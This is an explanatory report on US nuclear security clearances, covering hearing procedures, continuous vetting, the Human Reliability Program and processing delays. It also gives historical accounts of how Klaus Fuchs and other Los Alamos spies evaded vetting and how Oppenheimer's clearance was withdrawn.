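If the adjudicator is unsure about the physicist's parents, a security official talks to her and may grant the clearance based on her answers. If the official doesn't grant it, the case goes to a senior manager and then to headquarters, which can authorise a formal review. If it does, the manager sends her a letter setting out the case against her in as much detail as national security permits. She has 20 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, a lawyer who works for the department but not for the office that is trying to refuse her clearance. If she doesn't ask, the manager decides.

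The hearing should begin within 60 days of her request reaching the department's hearings office. As in a trial, she can hire a lawyer at her own expense, call witnesses, ask the judge to compel others to attend, and cross-examine the department's witnesses. But the judge can admit hearsay and consider statements from a confidential informant whom she can't question and, in some cases, classified records she can't see. She gets a summary of this evidence where security allows, and the judge must take her disadvantage into account.

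The judge has 30 days after receiving the transcript to decide. If officials use all the time the rules allow, the person under review will wait more than half a year for that decision. Either side can then appeal to a panel at headquarters, and the person under review has 30 days to do so. Courts rarely review the merits of clearance decisions.

The regulations also forbid the judge to consider how losing the person would affect the department's work. A laboratory can't save a scientist's clearance by showing that nobody else understands a particular weapon. This rule keeps talented people from getting easier treatment, but it also makes the judge ignore any harm to research, however serious.

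Formal review catches mistakes. The Defense Department has a similar process for its contractors, and its lawyers check each written case against an applicant before it goes out. The head of the department's hearings office told NISPPAC, a committee where officials and contractors discuss the rules for classified work, that the lawyers had reviewed 1,024 cases in a year and rejected 90, about one in eleven, for errors of fact or law (NISPPAC, 2026).

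### Observation after the grant

Once cleared, the physicist must tell security officials about foreign travel, close or continuing contact with foreigners, arrests, serious money trouble and a new partner who moves in with her. She must also report worrying behaviour by cleared colleagues. Directive 3 in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent Policy Guidance* sets these rules. If a problem comes up, adjudicators will treat her better for having reported it first.

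Under the old five-yearly reinvestigations, trouble in the first year could go unnoticed for the next four. Continuous vetting closes much of that gap with automated checks of criminal, financial, travel and public records. An arrest, a defaulted loan, a suspicious bank transaction or an unreported trip could each trigger an alert. DCSA is also enrolling contractors in Rap Back, an FBI service that sends a notice when police arrest someone whose fingerprints are on file.

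At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering routine reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. The Department of Energy had already stopped them and now reinvestigates a person only when continuous vetting turns up something questionable, its representative told the NISPPAC meeting.

Most alerts are minor. Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in a recent quarter, with an average review time of 13 days. It rated 92 percent as low risk, 6 percent as medium and 2 percent, or about 10,000 alerts, as high.

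When an alert points to a real concern, Department of Energy officials try to resolve it with the employee, much as they would with an applicant. If they can't, or if the threat is immediate, a security official can recommend suspending the clearance, and the manager must respond within two working days. A suspended employee loses access to classified material at once but keeps the right to a hearing.

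Less serious alerts can cause trouble by going unresolved. Contractors complained in September 2026 that open alerts had kept employees from moving to new positions or programmes. They couldn't find out how long a decision would take. DCSA has struggled to reach some of the people involved, who may have changed employers or left cleared work, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. The Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "poor" that spring, partly because planned improvements to continuous vetting were late.

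The checks also cover only what leaves a record. They can pick up an arrest or an unpaid loan, but not an employee telling a friend a secret over dinner. The government still relies on colleagues, need-to-know and the employee's own honesty to guard against that.

### The most dangerous jobs

If the physicist moved from calculating weapon designs to handling the weapons, she would also have to join the Human Reliability Program. Part 712 of the department's regulations requires this for people who work on, guard or transport nuclear explosives, or who have access to enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb. The program also covers some others who could do comparable damage.

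Every year her supervisor would review her behaviour at work, a doctor would examine her and a psychologist would interview her. She would take a written psychological test when she joined and every three years after that. A manager and a security official would consider the results before the department certified her for another year. She would also face unannounced drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. A supervisor who saw a safety or security concern would have to take her off the work immediately, without waiting to find out whether the concern was justified.

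The programme deals with a risk that the clearance process largely misses. A loyal employee with a clean record may be drinking heavily, severely depressed or furious with the laboratory, and in these jobs a single lapse in judgment could be catastrophic. The programme is the part of the nuclear system best suited to preventing sabotage, but it is hard to extend to a large workforce because it needs doctors, psychologists and attentive supervisors.

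### Delays, refusals and cost

ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) gives some of the department's averages for early 2025. An initial L clearance took 96 days, down from 101 in the previous quarter. Reinvestigating a Q holder took 239 days, up from 208. The department reinvestigates mainly people with an alert against them, so the 239-day average probably reflects unusually difficult cases.

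The best recent guide to the wait for a new Q is the Top Secret clearance that defence contractors' employees need. ClearanceJobs reported these averages, in days, in September 2026:

| Initial clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |

Adjudication now takes longer than the investigation at both levels. DCSA had spent the previous year working through its backlog of investigations. Across government, the average investigation time for the fastest 90 percent of high-risk cases, the group that includes Top Secret, fell from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 in the spring of 2026. But a backlog then built up at adjudication, where about 12,000 cases were waiting in March.

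The backlog of investigations has also begun to grow again. The Performance Accountability Council's main report puts it at 121,000 cases in the spring of 2026, while the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000 for the same quarter, up from a low of 98,000 in January. Continuous vetting has saved the government from reinvestigating everyone, but it accounts for part of the increase, because alerts that needed an investigator's attention rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the quarter.

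Older figures for clearance times need particular caution. GAO examined 305 statistics that seven agencies, including the Department of Energy, had supplied for one quarter of 2024, and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete. Because of a calculation error, much of what officials told Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took. Officials have since corrected the error and now report the average for all cases instead of the fastest 90 percent, so the latest times look longer partly because the reporting is more accurate.

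DCSA hopes that AI will shorten the wait. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bring them to a human. The September averages show no shorter wait for the typical applicant, and faster record checks would do little to speed up a case that spends four months with an adjudicator. A separate automated service may shorten adjudication more, since it approves simple cases without a manual review. By the spring of 2026, 39 of a planned 68 agencies were using it. The physicist, whose parents are in China, is unlikely to count as a simple case. There is less evidence for other uses of AI, such as software that looks for deception in a person's voice or face. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) reports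 critics' arguments that such software lacks scientific support and will compound errors.

Officials refuse very few people. The head of the Defense Department's hearings office told the NISPPAC meeting that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. The rate is high, even though the system resolves every doubt against the applicant, because most applicants give adjudicators no reason for doubt. Some people with something to hide presumably never apply, so the figure can't show how many unsuitable people the process keeps out or lets in.

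In 2019 the government charged $5,596 for the investigation behind a Q clearance. The delay can easily cost more, since an employer may pay a scientist for months before she can do the job. An Air Force trial recovered about $100 million a year in lost working time by cutting 60 to 80 percent from the time needed to admit already cleared contractors to a further category of intelligence secrets. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government work rather than go through the vetting.

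## Klaus Fuchs and the other Los Alamos spies

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, helped to design the first atomic bombs and gave the designs to the Soviet Union. He began spying in 1941, before the Q clearance existed, although people often cite him as a failure of the American clearance system. The Atomic Energy Commission did not take over the bomb programme until January 1947. British officers vetted Fuchs under wartime rules, and the Americans took their word for it.

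MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has since released its files on Fuchs. Reynolds (2003), in *How atom spy slipped security net*, reviewed them for the BBC and counted at least four occasions when someone raised a question about him. Each time, officials let him keep his access.

### The German report of 1934

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party as a student in the early 1930s and fled to Britain in 1933, when the Nazis came to power. The following year the German consul in Bristol told the city's chief constable that Fuchs had belonged to the party and made speeches in its election campaigns. British officials distrusted the information because it came from the German police. The chief constable of Birmingham later called the report "possibly biassed".

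They had some reason to doubt the report, since the Gestapo called many of its enemies Communists. But it was specific and true, and other refugees from Germany might have confirmed it. In March 1950 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, told the House of Commons that officials had investigated the report and found no support for it, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard 1950), but Reynolds found no sign in the files that anyone had examined it.

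### Wartime clearance in Britain

After war broke out, Britain interned Fuchs as an enemy alien, first on the Isle of Man and then in Canada. He was back in Edinburgh in 1941 when Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist, recruited him to work at Birmingham University on Tube Alloys, the British atomic bomb project. MI5 asked the chief constable of Birmingham whether Fuchs had attracted notice for his politics or his associates.

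The chief constable replied that he had not. He added that Peierls considered Fuchs trustworthy, and that Fuchs had promised to take only a "passive" interest in politics out of gratitude for British hospitality. Along with the German report, MI5 now had a blank police record, a reference from the man who wanted to hire Fuchs, and Fuchs's own promise.

MI5 had concerns about Fuchs but cleared him. Few people in Britain could do the calculations that Peierls needed. In *'What did you do to them Klaus?'*, a study of the case's effect on British scientists, Kassimeris and Price (2023) explain that officials cleared many scientists with Communist sympathies whom they would have turned down in peacetime, because winning the war came first.

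Fuchs offered his services to the Soviet Union in late 1941, after Germany invaded it, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. (The National Archives' catalogue entry *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* puts the offer in 1942.) He approached Jürgen Kuczynski, an exiled German Communist, who put him in touch with the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. From 1942 he met a GRU agent, Ursula Beurton, in and around Banbury in Oxfordshire and gave her secret documents. He later said the Soviet Union had a right to know about the bomb. Guy Liddell, an MI5 officer, described his motive as "ideological" and his recruitment as "self-sought", so no foreign agent had made an approach that anyone could have noticed.

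In 1943 Britain chose Fuchs, by then a British citizen, for the team of scientists it was sending to the Manhattan Project. Daphne Bosanquet, the MI5 officer handling his case, had heard from an informant in January that he took part in "the usual propagandist activities" but was never prominent in them. Later that year she wrote that he had done his job for some years without apparent trouble and could safely continue. She also thought, from reading his mail for two weeks, that he was unlikely to be in close touch with "anyone of interest".

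A colleague, A. d'Arcy Hughes, objected that a man like Fuchs could behave well in public and still be "passing information to undesirable quarters". MI5's officers were looking for political agitation and mistakenly treated a quiet life as a good sign, although a spy also has reason to live quietly. Hughes did not persuade them. Another officer, Major Garrett, argued that Fuchs would be "rather safer in America", where he would find it hard to meet Communists.

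### American trust in British assurances

Fuchs arrived in the United States in late 1943. According to a 1950 FBI summary of the case, General Groves of the Manhattan Project accepted an assurance from the British Supply Mission that British security had cleared every member of the British team. In April 1943, Army intelligence had taken full responsibility for the project's security, and the FBI had agreed to investigate project workers only when the Army asked. The project gave the FBI Fuchs's name in March 1944, after the FBI inquired about the British team, and told the FBI that August about his move to Los Alamos. The project never asked the FBI to investigate him.

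The British kept their doubts from the Americans. Garrett wrote of Fuchs in 1944 that it would not be "desirable to mention his proclivities" to the American authorities. The Americans were therefore relying on an investigation that had barely taken place, and they could not tell this from a one-line assurance.

An American inquiry might have turned up something new, because Fuchs's sister Kristel lived in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and her husband had belonged to the Communist Party there.

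### What Fuchs gave away

In New York, Fuchs worked on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. He helped work out how to control the huge diffusion plant that the Americans were building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. His new contact was Harry Gold, an American chemist whom he knew only as "Raymond". In June 1944, Fuchs passed on papers that included one of his own reports on diffusion.

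Fuchs moved to Los Alamos that August and stayed until June 1946. There he worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain an explosive chain reaction. He met Gold at his sister's house in February 1945 and in Santa Fe in June and September. At the June meeting, about six weeks before the first test of the plutonium bomb, he gave Gold a description of the bomb, including its main dimensions.

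Most of the Manhattan Project's scientists knew either how to produce the material for a bomb or how to design the weapon. Fuchs understood both, so his reports were useful to the Soviet Union, which had yet to do either.

### Harwell and the clearance of 1947

In 1946 Fuchs returned to Britain to work at the Atomic Energy Research Establishment at Harwell, where he became head of theoretical physics. This was the best opportunity to reconsider whether he was a security risk. The war was over, the Soviet Union was turning from an ally into an adversary, and in May a court had imprisoned Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviets. MI5 was re-examining its information on atomic physicists who were foreign-born or on the far left.

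By this time, Canada had also sent Britain a notebook with Fuchs's name in it, among many others. The notebook belonged to someone examined in a Canadian spy inquiry prompted by a Soviet defector's revelations. In March 1950, Attlee denied that Canada had sent any warning about Fuchs. Two weeks later, the Lord Chancellor, who had dismissed press reports on the case, had to correct himself in the House of Lords. According to Hansard, he said that only later events had given the name any significance.

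At MI5, Michael Serpell warned that Fuchs's political quietness "does not in the least alleviate the danger to security". Harwell's security officer, Henry Arnold, also reported concerns. MI5 put Fuchs under surveillance for several months from January 1947 and found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting the Soviets. He kept his job, and later that year he resumed contact by meeting Alexander Feklisov, a Soviet intelligence officer, at the Nag's Head, a London pub, according to History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs*.

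The Atomic Energy Commission made its own mistake in November 1947. A British official in Washington wrote to ask for clearance for Fuchs, who was due to visit the United States, and the commission's general manager granted it by letter about two weeks later. The Atomic Energy Act, by then in force, required the FBI to investigate people with access to Restricted Data, but the commission never sent the FBI Fuchs's name. Its policy was to accept British and Canadian clearances, just as those countries accepted American ones. The FBI could not recall the commission ever asking it to investigate a British or Canadian scientist. The wartime practice of relying on allies' clearances had continued under the new law, and Fuchs benefited from it a second time.

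### How codebreakers found him

Investigators found Fuchs through Venona, a secret U.S. project begun in 1943 to decrypt Soviet intelligence cables. The Soviets had used some of their encryption keys more than once, which allowed codebreakers to recover parts of the messages. Several cables concerned a source codenamed REST, later CHARLES, inside the Manhattan Project.

One cable referred to a technical report that REST had supplied in June 1944. In August 1949 the FBI obtained the report from the Atomic Energy Commission and saw that Fuchs had written it. A colleague could have passed it on, and MI5 also suspected Peierls, but other messages matched Fuchs's movements and not Peierls's.

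The FBI then gathered the rest of its information on Fuchs. His name was in the Canadian notebook and on a list of Communists and Soviet agents in a captured German document. This information was enough to raise serious doubts about him, but no one collected it until a decrypted cable prompted them to.

Neither government could use the cables in court without revealing that it had broken the code. MI5 opened Fuchs's letters and tapped his telephone, again without result, and decided to press him for a confession. Fuchs had told Harwell that his father was taking a university post in East Germany, and an interrogator, William Skardon, used this as a reason for a series of friendly interviews. In December 1949 Skardon told Fuchs that MI5 knew he was a spy. Fuchs denied it, but confessed the following month.

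The police arrested Fuchs on February 2, 1950. On March 1 he pleaded guilty to four charges under the Official Secrets Act, and the judge gave him the maximum sentence of fourteen years. The trial lasted an hour and a half. He left prison in 1959 and settled in East Germany.

MI5 could have kept Fuchs away from the bomb without proving that he was a spy. In 1941 it already had enough information to decide that a former Communist organiser was too great a risk. Attlee defended MI5 by telling Parliament that only the methods of a totalitarian secret police could have exposed Fuchs. That was a fair point, though only about the espionage itself, which surveillance had twice failed to detect.

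### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, was in effect a copy of the American plutonium design. Gibbs (2007), in *British and American counter-intelligence and the atom spies, 1941-1950*, concludes that the spies together brought the test forward by at least a year. Estimates for Fuchs alone are often one to two years. A news report in the online library of the Federation of American Scientists (1999) says only that Fuchs and two others cut "years" off the Soviet effort.

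Yuli Khariton, a senior physicist on the Soviet bomb project, also acknowledged Fuchs's help, writing after the Cold War that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to him. Khariton's statement deserves some weight because it took credit away from his own team.

Historians disagree partly because they have to guess how fast the Soviet scientists would have gone without help. Many were first-rate, and they could have designed a bomb themselves. They also had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium, and a stolen weapon design did little to speed that up. More than four years passed between Fuchs's June 1945 meeting with Gold and the Soviet test. If plutonium was the bottleneck for most of that time, the stolen design may have saved the physicists many months of work without bringing the test forward by as many months.

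The Soviets also had to check whether the stolen results were true, which took up some of the time they saved. Cook's *Radioactive Leak* reports that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that early reports of British and American atomic research were a trick to draw his country into expensive, fruitless work. A gain of one or two years is plausible, but nobody can measure it precisely.

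### Four more spies

For decades the public knew of only two Soviet spies at Los Alamos, Fuchs and David Greenglass. The release of the Venona decrypts in 1995 exposed a third, Theodore Hall. In *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, Klehr and Haynes (2019) used FBI files to identify a fourth, Oscar Seborer. George Koval, another Soviet spy, often appears in lists of Los Alamos spies, but he worked at Oak Ridge and at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, which produced the polonium that helped set off the bomb. His story comes mainly from Ann Hagedorn's biography, which a reviewer for the CIA (2021) summarises.

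| Spy | Job | What a check could have found | Motive | How and when discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Senior theoretical physicist in New York and at Los Alamos | Communist Party work in Germany; a Communist brother-in-law in Massachusetts | Belief that the Soviets had a right to the information | Venona, 1949; confession, January 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist on the plutonium bomb | Left-wing student politics at Harvard | Fear of an American monopoly on the bomb | Venona; public exposure in 1995 |
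| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Membership of the Young Communist League; Communist in-laws | Communist belief, family persuasion and some money | Harry Gold led the FBI to him, June 1950 |
| George Koval | Army health physicist at Oak Ridge and Dayton | Eight years in the Soviet Union; living parents there; invented jobs | Service as a trained GRU officer | FBI inquiry from 1954; Russia honoured him in 2007 |
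| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | Brothers and a sister in or close to the Communist Party | Communist belief | FBI informant, 1954–55; public exposure in 2019 |

Vetting did not expose any of the five as a spy. Investigators found them through decrypted cables, a confession that led to further arrests, an informant, and an inquiry into someone else. Seborer's case depended on the informant, Jack Childs, who carried messages for the American Communist Party and reported to the FBI. A lawyer who had handled Seborer asked Childs to help find out what had happened to Seborer in Moscow.

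Hall, Greenglass, Koval and Seborer were all born in the United States, which weakens the argument that foreigners were to blame. Senator John Bricker, for example, said after Fuchs's arrest that he had always opposed using foreign scientists on atomic projects.

### Which of them a modern investigation would have stopped

Koval would have had the most trouble passing an investigation like the one now required for a Q clearance. He was born in Iowa, but his family moved to the Soviet Union in 1932. He took Soviet citizenship, earned a degree in Moscow and trained with the GRU, which sent him back in 1940. When the US Army drafted him in 1943, he claimed that his parents were dead and made up jobs to account for the missing years. An investigator who checked where he had lived and worked over the previous ten years would almost certainly have caught him. The Army made only a cursory check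 and gave him a top-secret clearance.

Hagedorn told The Times of Israel (*'He was Red Army-trained and had full US security clearance'*) that Koval escaped notice partly because the project needed his scientific training and the Soviet Union was an ally. His Midwestern upbringing also helped him blend in. Today a foreign intelligence service would know about the ten-year check and try to build a background that could pass it.

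Greenglass would probably have failed too. He and his wife had been Young Communists. His brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who recruited him, lost a civilian job with the Army in early 1945 because of alleged Communist Party membership. Anyone who interviewed Greenglass's friends in New York could well have heard about his politics.

Seborer's later career suggests how officials might have treated him. In 1949 he was working at a Navy sonar laboratory when its commanding officer recommended removing him as a security risk. A review board reversed the recommendation three weeks later and asked for more investigation, and in April 1950 the laboratory decided to keep him. He transferred to another Navy office, where a former colleague reported him again. He was the only person in his unit without a clearance, and he resigned in June 1951. A month later he sailed for Europe, on his way to the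 Soviet bloc.

This process kept a spy away from some secrets without anyone realising he was a spy, which is about the most vetting can be expected to do. It also took almost two years. His brother Stuart, who Klehr and Haynes think belonged to the same spy ring, got through a loyalty inquiry in 1949 by indignantly denying any connection with Communism. Acquaintances vouched for him, and a general dropped the case because all the accusations were anonymous. Under the current rules, which resolve doubts against the applicant, officials would probably have refused both brothers clearance.

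Fuchs would have been ineligible for a Q clearance because he was never an American citizen. But he came to Los Alamos as a member of the British delegation, and the United States still relies on British vetting when it shares nuclear weapons data with Britain. A modern inquiry would have stopped him only if the British had taken their own file on him seriously or shown it to the Americans.

Hall is the hardest case to judge. He was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, with little adult life to investigate. He offered his help to the Soviets that October, while on leave in New York, so even a perfect investigation before he was hired would have found no espionage. It might have found left-wing views, but he shared those with many loyal colleagues. Any system that relies on a person's past has trouble with someone who changes his mind after he is cleared, and continuous checks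 of arrests and bank records would not have revealed what Hall was thinking.

A modern investigation would probably have stopped three of the Americans, and the evidence against Fuchs was strong enough to stop him as well. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because we now know that Communist sympathy was the right thing to look for. Such sympathy was common among scientists in 1944, and most of the sympathisers the project cleared never spied. A rule strict enough to exclude Hall would have excluded many of them too.

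Stricter checks may also have deterred people from applying. Koval turned down an offer to stay on at Dayton in 1946, when security checks were tightening and a new one would have exposed his lies. Seborer applied to return to Los Alamos as a civilian in May 1947 and withdrew a month later. Nobody knows why, but Soviet intelligence wanted him back there, and under the new law the FBI would have investigated him.

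### What compartmentation limited

Los Alamos had rules to limit the damage from a spy who got in. Need-to-know applied strictly to employees outside the scientific staff, while scientists had much broader access. In *Oscar Seborer* (2020), Carr, the laboratory's historian, uses wartime records to work out what these rules meant for each spy.

Seborer worked on the circuit that made the bomb's detonators fire at the same instant, and on instruments for the first test. He would have known little about producing plutonium, the physics of the weapon or the chemistry of its explosives. Greenglass knew the shapes of the explosive charges and how workers cast them. Carr judges that the two men had access to information of roughly equal value and limited scope, and rejects a claim in the *New York Times* that Seborer probably knew more than the other three Los Alamos spies. But Carr infers this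 from Seborer's job and the official policy, and nobody has found a record of what Seborer handed over.

The rules also had gaps. Staff could leave a safe open during working hours if an authorised person was watching it. Compartmentation protected the details of the bomb better than the idea behind it. In 1956 a laboratory official told investigators that someone with even a limited knowledge of nuclear physics could have worked out the basic principle of implosion from the information available in Seborer's last division.

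Compartmentalization did very little to restrain Fuchs, whose job was to understand how the parts of the project fitted together. He attended technical meetings that covered several divisions and knew something about the work of every major group in the laboratory. Tighter restrictions would have made him less useful to Los Alamos.

Koval had wide access for a different reason. He was a health physicist, and he needed to go everywhere to measure radiation and protect workers from it. He drove around Oak Ridge in an Army jeep and worked closely with its scientists. Though he was not senior, his safety job let him see more of the plant than most of its specialists could.

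Even the narrower reports had some value to the Soviets, who could compare them with one another. Hagedorn credits Koval with helping Moscow confirm what other spies had sent, which mattered to officials who feared a trick. Compartmentation is therefore less effective against several spies than against one.

### Positive vetting and the other reforms

Britain tightened its rules before it caught Fuchs. In March 1948 Attlee announced that the government would not employ people of doubtful reliability on its most secret work, and said membership of the Communist Party could involve a loyalty hostile to the state (Hansard 1948). By May, Harwell had dismissed three junior researchers over Communist connections. Fuchs, who had avoided open politics in Britain for years, continued to run Harwell's theoretical physics department.

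Fuchs's arrest two years later prompted a much wider review. A March 1950 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, describes an order to recheck the records of everyone at the atomic plants, including 3,000 people at Harwell. That autumn Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist at Harwell, disappeared to the Soviet Union. Attlee's government badly wanted to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States and knew it had to convince the Americans that British security had improved.

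As a result, Britain introduced positive vetting in the early 1950s for atomic work and other highly sensitive posts. Until then, officials had mostly checked whether MI5 or the police already had damaging information about a person, a method later known as negative vetting. Under positive vetting, they had to look for evidence of reliability. The candidate filled in a questionnaire and named referees, and investigators looked into the person's character and background.

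This would have dealt with one weakness in Fuchs's vetting, since he would have had to admit his party membership or lie about it in writing. It is less clear that the interviews would have helped. According to Attlee, Fuchs's close friends had never suspected him, and the universities where he had worked thought highly of his character.

Officials also widened the test. By January 1957, British policy covered people who had recently sympathised with Communism or Fascism in a way that raised doubts about their reliability, who associated with Communists or their sympathisers, or who were "susceptible to Communist pressure". The wording comes from instructions to the advisers who reviewed disputed cases, quoted in the LGBT Purge Fund's *Extract from the U.K. Hansard of January 30th, 1957* (2025). Officials had much more room to act on suspicion because they no longer needed proof of party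 membership.

In March 1950, the FBI urged the Attorney General to change how the Atomic Energy Commission dealt with allied scientists. It wanted any foreign security service that cleared a scientist to report what it had found, and it suggested that the scientist also fill out a questionnaire that the FBI could see. Either measure would have given Groves more information in 1943 than the assurance he received.

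The new caution was hard on Fuchs's colleagues. MI5 monitored the communications of several atomic scientists to see how they reacted to the arrest, and kept watching some of his closest associates for years. Peierls's wife, Genia, wrote to Fuchs in custody that even scientists' own friends would now suspect them. Kassimeris and Price found that tighter security kept some scientists from continuing classified work.

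Boris Davison, a mathematician who took over many of Fuchs's calculations at Harwell, was among those who came under renewed scrutiny. He was born in Russia, and his mother still lived there. Security officers cleared him, then checked and cleared him again after Pontecorvo fled. Davison offered to show them every letter he and his mother exchanged. Time reported that his case eventually went to the Cabinet anyway.

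## The withdrawal of J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance

Fuchs kept his clearance while he was spying. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, lost his in June 1954, although the board that heard his case had found him loyal and unusually good at keeping secrets. By then he mainly advised the government on which weapons to build and how to defend the country. He could not do this without access to Restricted Data, so losing his clearance took him out of the argument over policy.

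The Atomic Energy Act's test of character, associations and loyalty is broad enough that officials can reinvestigate an adviser's past because they dislike the advice, and the adviser will struggle to prove that this was their reason.

### What officials knew when they cleared him

The FBI opened a file on Oppenheimer in March 1941. His wife, brother and sister-in-law had all been Communists, as had Jean Tatlock, his former fiancée. He had given money through Communists to causes such as the Republican side in the Spanish Civil War. Army security officers knew this, but in July 1943 General Groves ordered them to clear him "irrespective of the information which you have", because the project could not do without him.

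Earlier that year Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French at Berkeley, had told Oppenheimer that a man named George Eltenton could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to help but did not report the conversation for months. In August he told Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, about Eltenton, but he withheld Chevalier's name and falsely said there had been three approaches. He named Chevalier in December, when Groves ordered him to, and in 1946 he told the FBI that he had made up the story he told Pash.

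The Atomic Energy Commission reviewed Oppenheimer's file in 1947 and voted unanimously to clear him. David Lilienthal, then its chairman, later testified that only the Chevalier episode had gravely worried him, and that he was reassured because Groves had known about it and kept Oppenheimer on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954) describes two more reviews that went in Oppenheimer's favour, one by Lilienthal's successor in 1950 and one at the Defense Department in 1953.

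### The hydrogen bomb and Borden's letter

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, called for an urgent effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the commission's General Advisory Committee, and all eight members at its October meeting advised against it. Nobody had a workable design, the effort would take resources from fission bombs, and the members had moral objections. Oppenheimer later insisted that he had opposed only a "crash program", according to Time's *A Matter of Character*. In January 1950, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

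An online history of the case, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, describes his other quarrels. He annoyed the Air Force by arguing for smaller battlefield weapons and better air defences when it wanted bigger bombs and the aircraft to carry them. He humiliated Strauss at a congressional hearing by making light of Strauss's fears about exporting radioactive isotopes. In 1953 President Eisenhower made Strauss chairman of the commission, and Strauss told the president that he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the atomic programme.

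The rules were also getting stricter. An executive order that Eisenhower signed in April 1953 required both that government employees be loyal and, now, that employing them be "clearly consistent with the interests of national security". On November 7 William Borden, until recently the staff director of Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. One of the commission's security officials called the allegations "a rehash of old stuff". The FBI thought Borden had distorted some of the facts but still considered Oppenheimer a serious threat.

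Senator Joseph McCarthy was then attacking Truman for being soft on Communism, and Eisenhower's staff worried that he would attack Eisenhower next. On December 3 the president ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and the country's secrets. Strauss told Oppenheimer of the order on December 21 and discussed his possible resignation. Oppenheimer asked for a hearing instead. The commission sent him 24 allegations. Twenty-three dealt with his left-wing ties and the Chevalier affair, and the other was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

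### The hearing

A three-member board chaired by Gordon Gray, a university president, heard the case from April 12 to May 6, 1954. Apart from Oppenheimer and his wife, 38 witnesses testified. The Federation of American Scientists counted 36 who called him loyal and one, Borden, who accused him of disloyalty. By one tally, 30 witnesses said he was not a security risk and five said he was.

Groves testified that he would be "amazed" if Oppenheimer ever knowingly did anything disloyal, but that he would not clear him under the Atomic Energy Act as he now read it, because even a 5 or 10 percent chance of danger was enough to refuse someone, however useful the person had been. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pressed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, believed that Oppenheimer was loyal but wanted the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better". Teller said that if the question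 was Oppenheimer's wisdom and judgement since 1945, it would be wiser to refuse clearance. He was objecting to Oppenheimer's advice, and he admitted to being "a little bit confused" about whether that objection belonged in a security case.

James Conant, who had served on the advisory committee, argued that if Communist sympathies lay behind Oppenheimer's view of the bomb, as some suspected, they should have affected his other advice too. Much of that advice, Conant said, had worked against the Soviet Union.

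Gray and the industrialist Thomas Morgan voted against clearance. They gave four reasons: Oppenheimer's disregard for security rules, his susceptibility to influence, his "disturbing" conduct over the hydrogen bomb and his lack of candour at the hearing. They accepted that he had not openly opposed the bomb after Truman's decision or refused to cooperate. But they held it against him that he had not promoted a policy he had advised against. They found that the project would have moved faster if he had "enthusiastically supported" it, as Time reported.

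The third member, the chemist Ward Evans, saw no evidence that Oppenheimer had hindered the development of the hydrogen bomb. He thought Oppenheimer was less of a risk than in 1947, when the commission had cleared him on much the same information.

### The commission's reasons

The commissioners upheld the board by four votes to one and announced their decision on June 29, the day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract expired. The majority opinion of the Atomic Energy Commission (1954), which Strauss, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell signed, rests on Oppenheimer's character and associations.

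The Chevalier affair was the strongest ground for withdrawing the clearance. Oppenheimer had admitted under oath that he told Pash a "whole fabrication and tissue of lies" about an espionage attempt, and that withholding Chevalier's name had impeded the investigation. The commissioners pointed out that he had committed a crime by telling the story in 1943 if it was false, and perjury in 1954 if it was true. He had also remained friends with Chevalier and visited him in Paris as recently as December 1953.

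The opinion gives five more examples of what the majority considered falsehood or evasion. In 1943, for instance, Oppenheimer asked a security officer what Rudy Lambert, a Communist Party official, looked like, but he later admitted that he had already met Lambert at least half a dozen times. The majority held that a man with access to war plans had to meet "exemplary standards" and that Oppenheimer had fallen far short of them. The case against him is serious and does not depend on who was right about the hydrogen bomb. A junior employee who lied to a counterintelligence officer about a Soviet approach could hardly expect to keep a clearance.

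Zuckert (1954), in *Statement by Commissioner Zuckert*, wrote that no single incident would have persuaded him to deny clearance, but that the incidents together made the risk too great. He stressed that a person could be a security risk without being disloyal. He also considered letting Oppenheimer's contract lapse, which would have avoided a ruling. According to the general manager's account in Campbell (1954), *Concurring Opinion of Commissioner Campbell*, the commission had used Oppenheimer on only six days in the previous two years. But other agencies relied on the commission's clearance when they consulted him, and Los Alamos still sent him its weapons reports, so Zuckert thought the question of his clearance would soon come up again.

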